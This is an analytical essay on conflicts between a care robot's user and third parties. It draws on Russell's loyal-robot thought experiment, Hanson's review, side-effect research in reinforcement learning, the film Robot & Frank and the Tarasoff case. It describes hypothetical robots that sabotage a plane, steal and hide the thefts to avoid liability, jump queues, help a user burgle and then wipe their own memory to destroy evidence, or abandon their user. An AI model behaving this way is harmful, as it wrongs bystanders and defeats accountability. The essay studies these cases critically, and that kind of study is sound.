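# Value conflicts between a care robot's user and the people around them

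## Care robots, their users and the people around them

A care robot helps a frail, ill or disabled person with daily tasks, health routines, safety or company. Most care robots serve one assigned user but work around relatives, paid carers, visitors and, in care homes, other residents. Anyone the robot affects other than its assigned user is a third party. What is good for the user is sometimes bad for a third party, and in some cases it wrongs them. The people who design, buy or set up a care robot therefore have to decide how far it should go on the user's behalf.

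Brian and Brenda Marquis, both 59, share an apartment in Durham, New Hampshire, with a wheeled robot they call Robbie. Brian has dementia and has had a traumatic brain injury since a car crash in 2012. Brenda, who has disabilities herself and uses a motorised wheelchair, takes care of him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*, Robbie spends much of its time at a charging station between the kitchen and the bedroom and comes out several times a day. It asks Brian whether he wants to exercise and, if he says yes, plays a workout video on its screen. It also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water. The full care protocol hangs on the couple's wall and includes medicine reminders, an evening routine, and prompts to wash that start only after Brian has gone into the bathroom.

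Brian is the assigned user, but Brenda may gain as much as he does. She used to order groceries online because she was afraid to leave him alone for long. Now she goes out to shop or play mahjong while Robbie stays with him. She had turned to robotics because the couple could not recruit enough home care. Robbie may also encounter guests, the researchers who run the pilot, and any aide the couple find. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Robbie has caused conflict between any of these people. The household is a useful starting point because it is ordinary and most of the problems a third party could face are already present on a small scale.

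### What care robots can do in late 2026

Robbie mainly gives reminders. It is a Stretch 4, a model that the Californian company Hello Robot launched in May 2026, and a University of New Hampshire laboratory runs it with funding from the US National Institute on Aging. In September 2026, the university's *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Helping Participants Stay Independent at Home* (2026) announced that the project's robot had completed a series of home tests, in which it generated health prompts on its own and checked that the person complied. The announcement mentions positive feedback but gives no figures. Sanborn's earlier *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (2025) describes the project's limits more openly. The pilots involved five families for about six months each. Momotaz Begum, the computer scientist who leads the technical work, told Sanborn that general-purpose AI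 was not ready for robots that serve people directly, so her team tailored the system to each participant. She called the system a research prototype that graduate students maintain.

Physical help is harder. The typical Stretch 4 has a telescoping gripper that can fetch a water bottle and hold it out for someone to drink through a straw. But when the New Hampshire laboratory showed a robot bringing a drink to a colleague, an engineer was operating it, according to a photo caption in the Associated Press' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026). Hello Robot's *Meet Stretch 4* lists the arm's payload as 2.5 kg extended and 4 kg retracted, too little to lift a person from a bed or a floor.

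Care robots' ability to converse is uneven too, at least with the people who most need it. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2025), in *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care*, tested a home therapy robot with five people with dementia, and its speech recognition frequently failed to understand them. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026), in *Co-STAR*, placed a robot with nine people with dementia for a week of daily sessions. The participants completed nearly half of the sessions, more than families usually manage when they lead the therapy themselves, but relatives often had to help start a session. The study was too small and short to read much into the completion rate. The relatives' involvement is more telling here, because the robot was meant to spare them work.

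General-purpose household robots are improving quickly from a low starting point. The company Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoid completed 56% of trials in 30 homes it had never been in, where it tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* compares this with 9% for a model that lacked pretraining on Figure's data about human behaviour. The company's results have not been independently peer reviewed, and none of the tasks involved caring for anybody. In August, experts interviewed for CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expected wider adoption at home to take years.

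Aaron Edsinger, who runs Hello Robot, told The Robot Report that robots like his are "fairly blind and dumb about people", and gave the example of a child or a pet standing behind the machine. Hello Robot's Stretch 4 has two 3D laser scanners and several wide-angle cameras to reduce these blind spots. These sensors also collect data about the child, and it is hard to see how a designer could make a robot fully able to avoid people without collecting some data about them.

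The conflicts a care robot can cause today are mostly about prompts, alerts, cameras and other people's time. A robot that robs a neighbour for its user is still hypothetical, so philosophers and film-makers have had to invent some of the starkest cases.

### Whose robot is it?

The word "user" can refer to several roles. The assigned user is the person the robot is meant to serve. The owner bought the robot or has legal control of it. Someone also configures it, deciding what it does, when, and what triggers it. A formal carer is trained and paid to look after the user, while an informal carer is a relative, friend or volunteer who does so. A bystander has none of these roles but is within reach of the robot or its sensors.

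One person can hold nearly all of these roles. Keith Platt lost most of his motor control in 2021 and can move only his shoulders, neck and head. Blasting News' *Hello Robot lancia Stretch 4* (2026), relaying an interview with TechCrunch, describes how he runs a Stretch through a voice-controlled phone app. He sends the robot through the house by itself, then takes direct control to handle objects. Getting himself a protein shake once took almost two hours and now takes minutes. If the robot knocked over a visitor's bag, Platt would very likely have been steering it. He is also an investor in Hello Robot and sits on its board.

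In the Marquis home, Brian is the assigned user, and Brenda is his carer and the one who first contacted the university. Begum's team adapts the software to the household, and the laboratory runs the pilot, so the laboratory's role is roughly that of an owner. With the roles divided this way, it is less obvious who the robot's principal is, meaning a person whose instructions or preferences the robot is designed to act on. A robot can have one assigned user and two principals, or an assigned user who is hardly a principal at all. If a user in Brian's position told the robot to stop the medicine reminders and his wife told it to continue, someone would need to have decided beforehand whose instruction it should follow. Giving priority to the user is one possible decision, and may well be the right one.

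### Alignment with four parties

Value alignment means making a system's behaviour fit human values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) splits this task into a technical part, which is getting a system to follow a chosen set of values or instructions safely, and a normative part, which is choosing the values and deciding how to choose them when people disagree. Solving the technical part would not remove the conflicts around a care robot, because someone would still have to decide whom the robot should obey.

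Much earlier work on alignment pictured one person and one machine, or one group and one machine. Gabriel and colleagues replace this with a relationship between four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. On their account an assistant is misaligned if it *disproportionately* favours

- itself at the expense of the user or of society, for instance by manipulating the user to reach its own goals;
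- the user at the expense of society;
- the developer at the expense of the user or of society;
- society at the expense of the user, for instance by unduly restricting the user's freedom for a collective goal.

A system is also misaligned if it harms the user or society while benefiting nobody, as when it breaks. A system that favours the user at the developer's expense does not count as misaligned. For example, strong privacy protection might make a product commercially unviable by ruining its business model.

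Conflicts between a care robot's user and the people nearby fall mostly under the second item. On this item, Gabriel and colleagues say assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal" to their users. The fourth item matters just as much, because a robot that refused every request that might bother someone would fail a user who has few other ways to act in the world.

The account fits care robots imperfectly. It concerns assistants that plan and carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and it treats an assistant as aligned with a user if it benefits people when they ask and in the way they expect. Brian does not ask to be prompted to wash; the robot prompts him because he would otherwise forget. A user in his position could be said to ask in advance, by agreeing to the protocol. That is probably the best reading, but it relies heavily on one moment of agreement by a person whose condition changes.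 "Society" is also a rather broad term for a wife, a home aide and a downstairs neighbour. These third parties, together with the norms they share, form the community around the robot. Their claims on it differ, since an aide works beside it every day, while a neighbour may never learn that it exists.

The answer then depends on what "disproportionately" means. Gabriel and colleagues look to principles that come out of a fair social process and that people with different outlooks could endorse, including principles about rights, because they do not think designers can settle the question just by weighing one party's interests against another's. This approach is sensible for a whole country, but it is less helpful when a robot has only seconds to respond to two people who want different things.

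### Local duties and universal norms

A local duty is a duty that the robot has to one person because somebody assigned it to that person. Robbie should remind Brian to take his medicine, and it owes no such reminder to the plumber. A universal norm protects everyone and binds every agent whatever its role. The norm against theft is the standard example: it protects the plumber's tools from Brian's robot exactly as it protects them from Brian. (Talk of a robot's duties is shorthand. The obligations presumably belong to the people who build and deploy it, who meet them through the way it behaves.)

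Local duties are not suspect in themselves. A home aide who gave every stranger on the street as much attention as her client would be a bad aide, and Gabriel and colleagues accept that the very idea of an assistant allows some partiality towards its user. It is harder to say where that partiality should stop. If the robot put everyone's interests on a single scale, gave the user's extra weight, and did whatever scored best, a large enough benefit to the user would justify almost any harm to a bystander. Gabriel and colleagues are doubtful about this kind of balancing, and point out that we often think of people as having rights that others must respect. Read strictly, such a right is a side constraint, a limit on permissible actions that no benefit to the user can outweigh.

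Strict side constraints also have awkward results. If the norm against taking other people's property never gives way, a robot must not use a neighbour's spare inhaler for a user who cannot breathe, and few neighbours would want that rule enforced. Most people probably think such norms should outweigh ordinary benefits but yield in emergencies. People can follow that principle easily, but it is hard to specify for a machine.

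### Four routes to harm

A robot can harm a third party by taking something from them for the user. It might use food a flatmate was saving, or book an appointment that someone else needed more. This can happen without the user wanting it or even knowing about it, so this kind of harm matters most for robots that choose their own means to a goal.

A care robot can also help its user do wrong, as in the film *Robot & Frank*. The user intends the wrongdoing, and the robot gives physical help, cover or encouragement. A user who controls the robot directly, as Platt does, is more clearly responsible, but the robot's help still harms the victim.

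Present-day care robots most readily affect the people around the user by recording them. The New Hampshire system uses cameras, motion detectors and door sensors, and a door sensor responds to the cleaner as well as to the patient. Sanborn reports that the team is exploring wearable devices for families who dislike video at home. These would help guests too, since a wristband mostly measures the person wearing it. Remote operation also lets an outsider see into the home. Owners of NEO, a household humanoid sold by 1X, can schedule a session in which an employee steers the robot through unfamiliar chores. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the employee sees the home through the robot's cameras. The company promises to blur people in view, but letters on the table would still be legible.

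A robot can use up help or space that other people need. In one New Hampshire household, the team set the robot to remind a man to go for a walk with his wife whenever the temperature passed 65 degrees Fahrenheit. The reminder is kind, but it also commits his wife's afternoon. The University of New Hampshire's *UNH Awarded $2.8 Million to Develop Robots* describes the project's earlier design, in which the robot alerts a remote human carer when a patient ignores several prompts to take medicine. This is plainly a good idea with one patient, but if one carer is on duty for thirty patients, each alert takes attention from somebody else. A robot can also take up shared space, for example by waiting in a corridor to be near its user and obstructing anyone in a wheelchair.

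Research on care robots has given these harms less attention than harms to users. In *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 248 publications on social robots in the care of older people and sorted the ethical hazards and opportunities by whom they affect: care recipients, carers and facilities, or society and the health system. Most of their categories concern care recipients. They list conflicts between the groups separately, among the questions the literature leaves unsettled. Counting categories is a crude way to measure attention, and their search dates from early 2023, but the imbalance is unsurprising in a field that began by studying whether robots are good for patients.

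Many of the dilemmas in that literature set a user's wishes against their own health. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish such conflicts within one person from conflicts between people. One man in the New Hampshire pilots at first liked the idea of a daily reminder to put on the right shoes for his walk, but later found it intrusive because he felt he could manage without it. Whether the robot should keep reminding him is a question about his independence and safety, and no one else has a stake in it. Another man in the pilots was recovering from a hip fracture and sometimes tried to get out of bed at night, so his household needed an alert. His wish to get up conflicts at first only with his own safety. It becomes a conflict with his wife if the alert wakes her at three every morning and she has to get up.

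## Russell's thought experiment of a robot loyal only to its owner

The night-time alert trades one man's safety against his wife's sleep. Software that counted only his safety would sound the alert whenever he stirred, however tired she was. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) imagines an extreme version of this design, a robot named Robbie that belongs to a woman named Harriet and considers only her preferences. (Russell's Robbie is fictional and unrelated to the Marquises' robot of the same name.) Harriet is both owner and assigned user, and everyone else in the story is a third party.

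Russell uses the term "loyal" AI for a robot that considers only the interests of its owner, Harriet, and ignores everyone else's. This appeals to a designer because the robot never has to trade one person's interests off against another's.

### What the loyal robot does

Harriet has forgotten that her twentieth anniversary dinner is at seven, and she is due to meet the secretary-general at 7:30. She cannot cancel either. Her robot, Robbie, tells her not to worry, because it has arranged a computer malfunction that will delay the secretary-general's plane, and the two can meet for lunch tomorrow instead.

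Russell argues that the problem arises only if Harriet is indifferent to other people. Robbie then has no reason to avoid interfering with planes or stealing from other people's online bank accounts. If she is scrupulous and cares about others, a robot that serves her preferences will never consider the scheme, because she would hate it.

The robot picks the plan that scores highest on its objective, so it can harm other people without malice if the objective leaves that harm out. Russell gives the example of a robot that works on the climate with a long list of things Harriet cares about, such as sea level and rainfall. The list omits the colour of the sky, so if an orange sky allowed slightly better rainfall, the robot would turn the sky orange. He told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, that fossil fuel companies already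 behave this way, pursuing profits and neglecting the side effects.

Robbie's cleverness makes the story dramatic, but even a very simple machine that wakes a carer every night has the same gap in its objective.

### Why making someone pay does not fix it

One legal response is strict liability, which would make Harriet or the manufacturer pay for any harm Robbie did, without anyone having to prove fault. Russell compares this to the rule in most US states that makes a dog's owner pay if the dog bites a small child in a park. Robbie would then have a reason to avoid harm that Harriet would have to pay for.

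Russell thinks liability fails because it makes the robot weigh the owner's expected penalty but not the victim's loss. Suppose a theft would bring Harriet 10 but cost her 100 if anyone traced it. If the risk of detection is one in five, the expected penalty is 20, so Robbie leaves the money alone. If Robbie can cut the risk to one in a hundred, the expected penalty falls to 1 and the theft is worth 9, so liability gives Robbie a reason to get better at hiding thefts.

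He treats this as a case of what he calls the loophole principle: if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to do something, people will generally fail to write a prohibition that stops it from doing that or something equivalent. He compares this to tax law, whose loopholes people have been trying to close for thousands of years. In the interview with Carroll he gave a grimmer example, in which an AI system whose only goal is to return carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels gets rid of the humans who produce it. When its makers forbid killing, it runs a decades-long social media campaign that persuades people to stop having children.

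The argument is strongest for a machine that can outwit investigators. Today's care robots cannot, and holding their makers liable probably does some good, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to change the design. But the company, too, pays only for harms that are discovered.

Many of Robbie's habits would be legal. When sent out for groceries, it cuts in at the checkout whenever it can. If a passer-by has a heart attack on the way home, it keeps walking, because Harriet's ice cream might melt. Russell claims that such conduct becomes intolerable on a large scale. Most people don't exploit legal loopholes, either because they grasp the moral principle behind the rules or because they are not ingenious enough to find them. Robbie is ingenious and has no such principle. A person who pushes in now and then delays everyone else by a few minutes, whereas a robot would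 push in at every opportunity, and so would every other robot of the same model. Russell expects that societies would end up passing hundreds of new laws a day to keep pace.

A Harriet who enjoyed other people's suffering would be worse still, because a loyal robot would look for ways to cause it. Russell follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else, and proposed leaving malicious preferences out of the calculation. This deals with cruelty but not with indifference, which is far more common.

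### The robot that walks out

Russell then considers the opposite design, a utilitarian robot that gives everyone's preferences equal weight and maximises the total. Harriet comes home after a long day with no lunch and asks for dinner. Robbie replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, that it is leaving now, and that she should cook for herself. (In a talk that Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)* describes, the robot goes to Sudan.)

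Russell objects on practical grounds that nobody would spend a small fortune on a robot whose first significant act is to leave, so no company would build one, and the people in Somalia would be no better off. A more serious objection applies to care robots. Harriet can make her own dinner, but an assigned user who cannot get out of bed may have nobody else in the house, perhaps because the family cut back on other help when the robot arrived. The robot's makers have led that person to depend on it, so they owe that person more than they owe a stranger in equal need. A purely impartial robot would give this special duty no weight.

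Russell concludes that Robbie needs some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps an amount related to what she paid. If society wanted the robot to help others as well, it might have to compensate her. He also suggests that robots would coordinate so that they did not all go to Somalia at once. This idea has some merit, because each additional robot would do less good there than the one before, and at some point cooking Harriet's dinner would be the most useful thing left to do. But it relies on robots being plentiful, so it would not help the first few thousand owners.

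### Why one weight is not enough

Russell gives no formula for "some amount of loyalty". The simplest would be to multiply Harriet's gains by a weight, *w*, and have the robot maximise

*w* × (Harriet's gain) + (others' gains).

With *w* = 1 the robot is impartial, and as *w* grows it comes closer to pure loyalty. Two of the stories can illustrate this with invented numbers. If jumping the queue benefits Harriet by 3 and harms the other shoppers by 6 in total, the robot jumps only when 3*w* > 6, or *w* > 2. If staying to cook benefits Harriet by 5 while leaving would benefit strangers by 20, the robot stays only when 5*w* > 20, or *w* > 4.

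| Weight on Harriet | At the checkout | At dinner time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Waits its turn | Leaves to help strangers |
| Between 2 and 4 | Jumps the queue | Leaves to help strangers |
| Above 4 | Jumps the queue | Stays and cooks |

No value of *w* produces a robot that waits its turn and then cooks dinner. Middle values are the worst, because the robot wrongs the shoppers for Harriet's sake and then abandons her.

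With different numbers, a single weight could give the right answer in both of these cases. If jumping the queue cost the others 15, the robot would do it only if *w* were above 5, so a weight of 4.5 would work for both. But one weight has to work for every case the robot meets. To stop the robot from wronging others for Harriet's benefit, *w* must be smaller than the victims' loss divided by her gain, and for many petty wrongs that ratio is barely above 1. The robot will stay at home only if *w* is larger than the strangers' gain divided by Harriet's, which could be in the hundreds if the strangers are starving.

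The example is also a reason not to tie a robot's loyalty to its price. If more expensive robots had a higher *w*, rich people's robots would push in front of poor people's.

Relying on Harriet's good character does not help either. Russell represents concern for others with a "caring factor", so that Alice's overall utility is her own well-being plus some factor times Bob's. If Harriet's factor is *c*, a robot that faithfully maximises her overall utility jumps the queue when 3 is greater than 6*c* (*c* below a half) and stays for dinner when 5 is greater than 20*c* (*c* below a quarter). This is the same table with *w* replaced by 1/*c*. But plenty of people would be ashamed to push in and would also expect the robot they bought to make dinner, so their concern for strangers evidently does not work like a single number.

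### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson raises two objections in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The first is that Russell's compromise brings back the problem it was meant to solve, because giving Harriet any extra weight could lead Robbie to steal or cut in line for her.

Hanson is plainly right that this could happen. If Robbie moves money from a stranger's account to Harriet's, and a pound is worth the same to both of them, any weight above 1 on Harriet's interests is enough to justify the theft. But most real thefts destroy value as well as moving it. Someone who loses a wallet also loses an afternoon cancelling cards, so a slight preference for Harriet would not justify taking it. How often Robbie would steal depends on how large the weight is.

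But the objection also understates the problem with an impartial robot. Even with *w* at exactly 1, the robot would take a rich neighbour's spare blanket if Harriet were colder than he was. Russell answers a similar worry about utilitarians who would take one person's organs to save five others. He says such a policy would make life intolerably insecure for everyone, so a proper utilitarian would reject it. This answer applies quite well to robots, since thousands of them would run the same software and the public would eventually find out what it did. It is less convincing when what a robot takes is so small or the taking so well hidden that nobody would feel insecure.

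Hanson's second objection is that Russell seems to imagine a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, the other robots would watch for violations and coordinate to discourage them. Hanson expects that robots in that world would cheat no more than smart human servants would.

This argument has some merit. In the queue example, each jump gives one owner 3 and takes 6 from the others, so if everyone's robot did it, the average owner would lose. Owners would have good reason to want a rule against it and robots that enforced the rule. Everybody in a checkout queue can also see what happened.

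The objection is much weaker for the people around a care robot. A low-paid home aide or the resident in the next room may have no robot to defend them, and a robot loyal only to someone else has no reason to protect them unless its owner benefits. A private flat may have no second robot, and adding one would mean another set of cameras. The comparison with servants also overlooks that a human servant can refuse an order to steal or go to the police afterwards, while Russell's loyal robot by definition does neither. Hanson therefore needs the watching robots to provide the check that a servant's conscience would have provided, as well as the watching that neighbours would have done.

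### Harming people and failing to help them

The formula doesn't distinguish between harming others, as Robbie does to the other shoppers when it jumps the queue, and failing to help strangers, as it does when it stays to cook. Weighting the two differently would solve the problem, at least with the invented numbers. Suppose Harriet's gains and harms to others count in full, but benefits to others count at a tenth. Jumping the queue then scores 3 − 6 = −3, so the robot waits. Leaving for Somalia scores 2 and making dinner scores 5, so it stays.

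Readers of Hanson's review argued about whether this is a real difference. One commented that a negative weight on harming people is the same as a large positive weight on helping them. Another replied that a utility function can treat departures from the status quo asymmetrically if it includes some idea of the status quo. The reply is mathematically correct. Philosophers have long disputed whether the difference matters morally, and Russell leans toward those who judge acts by their consequences. He accepts that a machine may do better by following moral rules than by calculating the consequences each time, and that people's distress at a broken rule is itself a consequence, but he denies that breaking a rule has infinite weight.

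A side constraint against harming others amounts to giving those harms infinite weight. A robot that counted harms in full would still jump the queue if Harriet stood to gain 7, but a side constraint would stop it.

O'Keefe et al. (2025), writing in the *Fordham Law Review*, argue that AI agents should be loyal to their principals only within the bounds of the law. They want agents in high-stakes settings to comply rigorously with a broad set of legal requirements, including core parts of criminal law. Strict liability would penalize theft, but a clever robot could avoid the penalty by leaving no evidence. A robot that complied with the law as they propose would not steal even if nobody could ever find out. They are mainly concerned with settings such as government, but the law also covers the bank account, though it would not help with the checkout queue.

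Any such design is still vulnerable to Russell's loophole principle. If the robot is still searching for the best outcome for Harriet, it may find an action that is as close as possible to the forbidden one without technically being it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay that defends giving AI systems rule-like motivations, concedes that its argument does not remove this worry, which it calls the "nearest unblocked strategy". The constraint is probably safer in a robot with modest goals, because a machine that prompts Brian to drink water has little to gain from getting around the rules.

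Even if a robot respected its constraints perfectly, someone would have to decide what they cover. Almost everything a care robot does makes somebody slightly worse off. For example, people downstairs can hear its motor, and it takes up room in the lift. A strict ban on harm would therefore stop it from doing almost anything. Exempting trivial harms is the sensible answer, but trivial harms add up, which is Russell's worry about the checkout queue.

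Risk causes a similar problem. Suppose an errand carries a one-in-a-million chance of knocking somebody over. No one would say a single errand violates anybody's rights, yet a fleet that ran a million errands a day would knock someone over about once a day. If the constraint forbids all risk, the robots cannot move. If it allows risks below a certain level, somebody has to choose the level, and they will do so by weighing the errands' benefits against their harms, which the constraint was supposed to rule out.

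A rule against harming people would not require Robbie to help the passer-by who has a heart attack on the way home, because Robbie did not cause it. Most people would expect the robot at least to call an ambulance. A limited duty to rescue could require help when the need is grave and the inconvenience to Harriet is small, such as melted ice cream. The designer would then have to explain why the same duty does not require the robot to go and help people in Somalia. The likely answers are that the passer-by is near and that nobody else may come, which are plausible reasons but hard to turn into numbers.

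### Worse off than what?

A designer needs a baseline to say that a robot has made someone worse off. Researchers who study side effects have had to address this directly, because a program cannot avoid making things worse until somebody defines "worse".

Much of this research uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Early work mostly concerned a single agent's effects on its surroundings, and *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) still listed settings with several agents among the open questions. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman's *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) was an exception. Its agent estimates the reward others will get by working out what it would get in their place. This works only if the agent and the others share some goals, and a robot shares few with a tired home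 aide.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead gave the agent a range of guesses about how much reward others could still obtain after it had finished. The agent maximises

α₁ × (its own reward) + α₂ × (the others' expected future reward).

They call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". If the agent's own reward stands for Harriet's gain, *w* is simply α₁ divided by α₂.

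They tested this in a small grid world where two agents each had to build a box in a factory with only one key. Each step subtracted a point. With α₁ at 1 and α₂ at or near zero, the first agent finished its box and left with the key. It scored −24, and the second agent, which could not finish, scored −123. Once α₂ rose above about 0.011, the first agent returned the key on its way out. Its score fell by one point, to −25, and the second agent's improved to −33. When α₂ was above 1, the first agent waited while the other used the key first, which reversed the two scores and left the total at −58.

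The first threshold is very low because the agent loses one point by returning the key and saves the other agent ninety. In the earlier formula, the agent returns the key for any *w* below 90. A robot can therefore be heavily partial to its user and still help third parties when doing so barely affects the user, which is encouraging for everyday cases such as moving out of a wheelchair's way. The low threshold doesn't help with a theft in which Harriet gains nearly as much as the victim loses.

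Another test shows how too much concern for one person can inconvenience others. Three agents wanted to reach an exit, and the shortest path crossed a garden belonging to the second agent, who lost 20 points whenever someone walked through it. When the first agent gave the second agent's losses no weight, it walked straight through. With a weight of 1, it went around. With a weight of 10, it spent 50 points on a fence, which forced the third agent to take the long way too. The fence is reasonable by the formula, since at that weight a single trespass counts as a loss of 200 points. An over-protective care robot might treat visitors in a similar way.

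Alamdari and colleagues also tried a version that comes closer to distinguishing harming from not helping. The agent loses reward if others end up with worse prospects than they had at the start, but gains nothing by improving those prospects. They tested it with a doll that several agents wanted to play with in turn. An agent that maximised the others' expected reward put the doll near most of them. The agent penalised only for making things worse left it where it was, because moving it would have made one of the others walk further. This penalty is still not a side constraint, because, as they note, the agent might do damage and then just enough good to make up for it. A robot could take a neighbour's medicine and leave something of equal value on the doorstep.

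The initial state is only one possible baseline. Alamdari and colleagues describe earlier work by Krakovna and others that also considered what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, and what would happen if it did nothing at the current step. The choice of baseline affects whether a robot loses points for walking past the man with the heart attack. He was well in the initial state, so under that baseline the robot loses points if nobody treats him, even though it did not cause his illness. Under either of the other two, it loses no points, because he would have collapsed even if the robot had done nothing. The current-step baseline also has a flaw. If the robot has left a pan on a hot stove, doing nothing now would let the kitchen burn, so the fire is treated as part of the baseline.

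None of the three explains why it is wrong to jump a queue but not to join one. A robot that takes its turn and buys the last loaf leaves the next customer worse off than if it had stayed at home, but it has not wronged him. To tell the cases apart, the robot needs to know who is entitled to what. In a queue, that depends on the rule people follow there, which may be order of arrival in a shop and urgency in a hospital. The robot cannot work this out from how much reward each person loses.

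Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their main method assumes that the agent finishes before the others act, which might suit a household robot that works while everyone is out. It can also give an agent a reason never to finish, since the penalty for its effect on others comes only at the end. They did not try to work out where realistic estimates of other people's interests would come from, and they point out that different people's rewards may not be on the same scale, which is also a problem for rules that combine several people's preferences. The results come from grid worlds with a handful of agents, so they show that the idea can work when the interests are known. A care robot would not know a visiting nurse's interests and would have to learn about them by watching her or asking.

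Their experiments also include only one agent that doesn't follow a fixed routine. Thirty robots at a pharmacy counter would be a different case, because each might delay the other customers by only a few seconds. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) addresses side effects in systems with several agents, where the first step is to work out how much of the harm to attribute to each agent.

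## A care robot that helps its patient steal: the film "Robot &amp; Frank"

Russell's Robbie thinks up its own schemes, which would appall a decent owner. In *Robot & Frank*, a 2012 comedy-drama directed by Jake Schreier and written by Christopher Ford, the user himself wants to steal, and his care robot helps him.

Frank Weld, an ageing jewel thief who has served time in prison, lives alone, and his memory is getting worse. His son Hunter, a lawyer with a family of his own, is tired of visiting every week but does not want to put his father in full-time care, so he buys him a robot. It gives Frank a fixed daily routine and tries to keep his mind active with hobbies such as gardening. Frank is wary of it until he realises that nobody programmed it to tell lawful hobbies from criminal ones, and that it can help him pick locks.

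Their first burglary is at the local library, where they steal an antique copy of *Don Quixote* because Frank wants to win over the librarian. Frank's daughter Madison, who objects to the robot on ethical grounds, comes home from a charity trip and tries to make him get rid of it. He keeps it, and the two of them steal jewels from Jake, the rich young developer in charge of renovating the library. The police begin questioning and watching Frank. The robot persuades him to erase its memory, which could incriminate him. It argues that it is not a real person and exists only to help him, which it can best do by keeping him out of jail. Frank moves into a care home. When his family visits, he slips Hunter a note hinting that the jewels are under the tomato plants in the robot's garden.

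### From a health goal to a burglary

Hunter gave the robot a goal, his father's health, and left the means open. An absorbing project is a sensible way to help a man who is losing his memory, and burglary absorbs Frank because he has to hold a plan in his head, practise an old skill and care how things turn out. As therapy, it may be better than gardening. Because the goal covers only Frank's health, the harm to Jake and to the library's readers doesn't count against the burglary.

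The burglaries hurt Frank's family as well. Elder's *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots* argues that the robot, by adapting to Frank's interests, lets him relive his glory days but further estranges him from relatives who suffered for his earlier crimes and resent his return to stealing. The relatives it harms include Hunter, who bought the robot partly to make his own life easier.

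The robot lacks the ordinary norm against taking other people's property, and that norm has to apply to the means it uses to look after Frank's health. More concern for Frank's legal safety would not have been enough. The robot has that concern by the end of the film, and it leads to the destruction of evidence, much as strict liability would lead Russell's robot to hide its thefts. Concern for the family's feelings might have stopped the robot from helping Frank steal, but only because this family disapproves of burglary.

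That norm would have left both the goal and the idea of a project intact. Frank could have opened practice locks at the kitchen table while the robot timed him. But the norm must also cover helping someone steal. An accomplice may be asked only to carry a bag or keep track of when the lights go off next door, and each request is innocent by itself. A robot that checked every action separately could help with an entire burglary without taking anything itself. It has to work out what the requests are for, which is easy when the user plans the burglary with it and much harder when he doesn't.

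### What a role can permit

A special obligation is a duty owed to a particular person because of a promise, a relationship or a job. A care robot's local duty to its user is modelled on this kind of obligation. Role morality is the related idea that a job can change what its holder may do. A defence lawyer may keep a guilty client's secret and argue for his acquittal, though it would be shabby for a neighbour to do the same. A paid carer may spend the afternoon with her client even if someone across the road is lonelier.

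The carer's role reduces how much help she owes to strangers but not her duty to avoid harming them, so she still may not take the lonely neighbour's television for her client. The lawyer's role goes further, since a successful defence can leave a victim without justice. People accept this because the legal system also provides a prosecutor to argue the other side and a judge to oversee the case. Nobody represents Jake when the robot helps Frank steal from him, so the same justification doesn't apply to the robot.

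A role also cannot pass on a permission that nobody had. Neither Frank nor Hunter has a right to Jake's jewels, so neither can authorise a robot to take them. American agency law, which governs people (agents) who act on behalf of others (principals), is similar. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that an agent's authority generally extends only to what the principal may lawfully do. The agent only has to obey lawful instructions, and remains personally liable for an unlawful act even if the principal ordered it.

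The local duty to look after Frank probably never included stealing jewels for him, so it doesn't conflict with the universal norm against theft here. But Frank still needs something to do, and a robot that refuses the burglary still has a duty to find him another project. The duty and the norm truly conflict only when the robot has no innocent way to meet the user's need, as when a user cannot breathe and the only inhaler within reach is a neighbour's spare.

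### The duty to protect in Tarasoff

The robot's refusal to take part does not protect Jake if Frank carries out the theft alone. Psychotherapists also serve one patient at a time, and a California court had to decide what they owe someone a patient threatens.

Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff on 27 October 1969. Her parents alleged that about two months earlier he had told Lawrence Moore, his psychologist at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, that he was going to kill her. Moore asked the campus police to help get Poddar committed. Officers detained Poddar but let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from Tatiana. Moore's superior then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered staff to destroy the copies and Moore's therapy notes, and ruled out any further attempt to have Poddar detained. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents.

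In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court of California held that Tatiana Tarasoff's parents could pursue a claim against the therapists for failing to protect her. The court did not find that the therapists had been negligent. The duty arises when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else. The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which, depending on the case, may mean warning the victim or someone likely to tell them, calling the police or taking some other step. Justice Mosk agreed with the result but wanted the duty to apply only when a therapist had actually predicted violence, because he thought such predictions were too unreliable for anyone to judge what another therapist should have foreseen.

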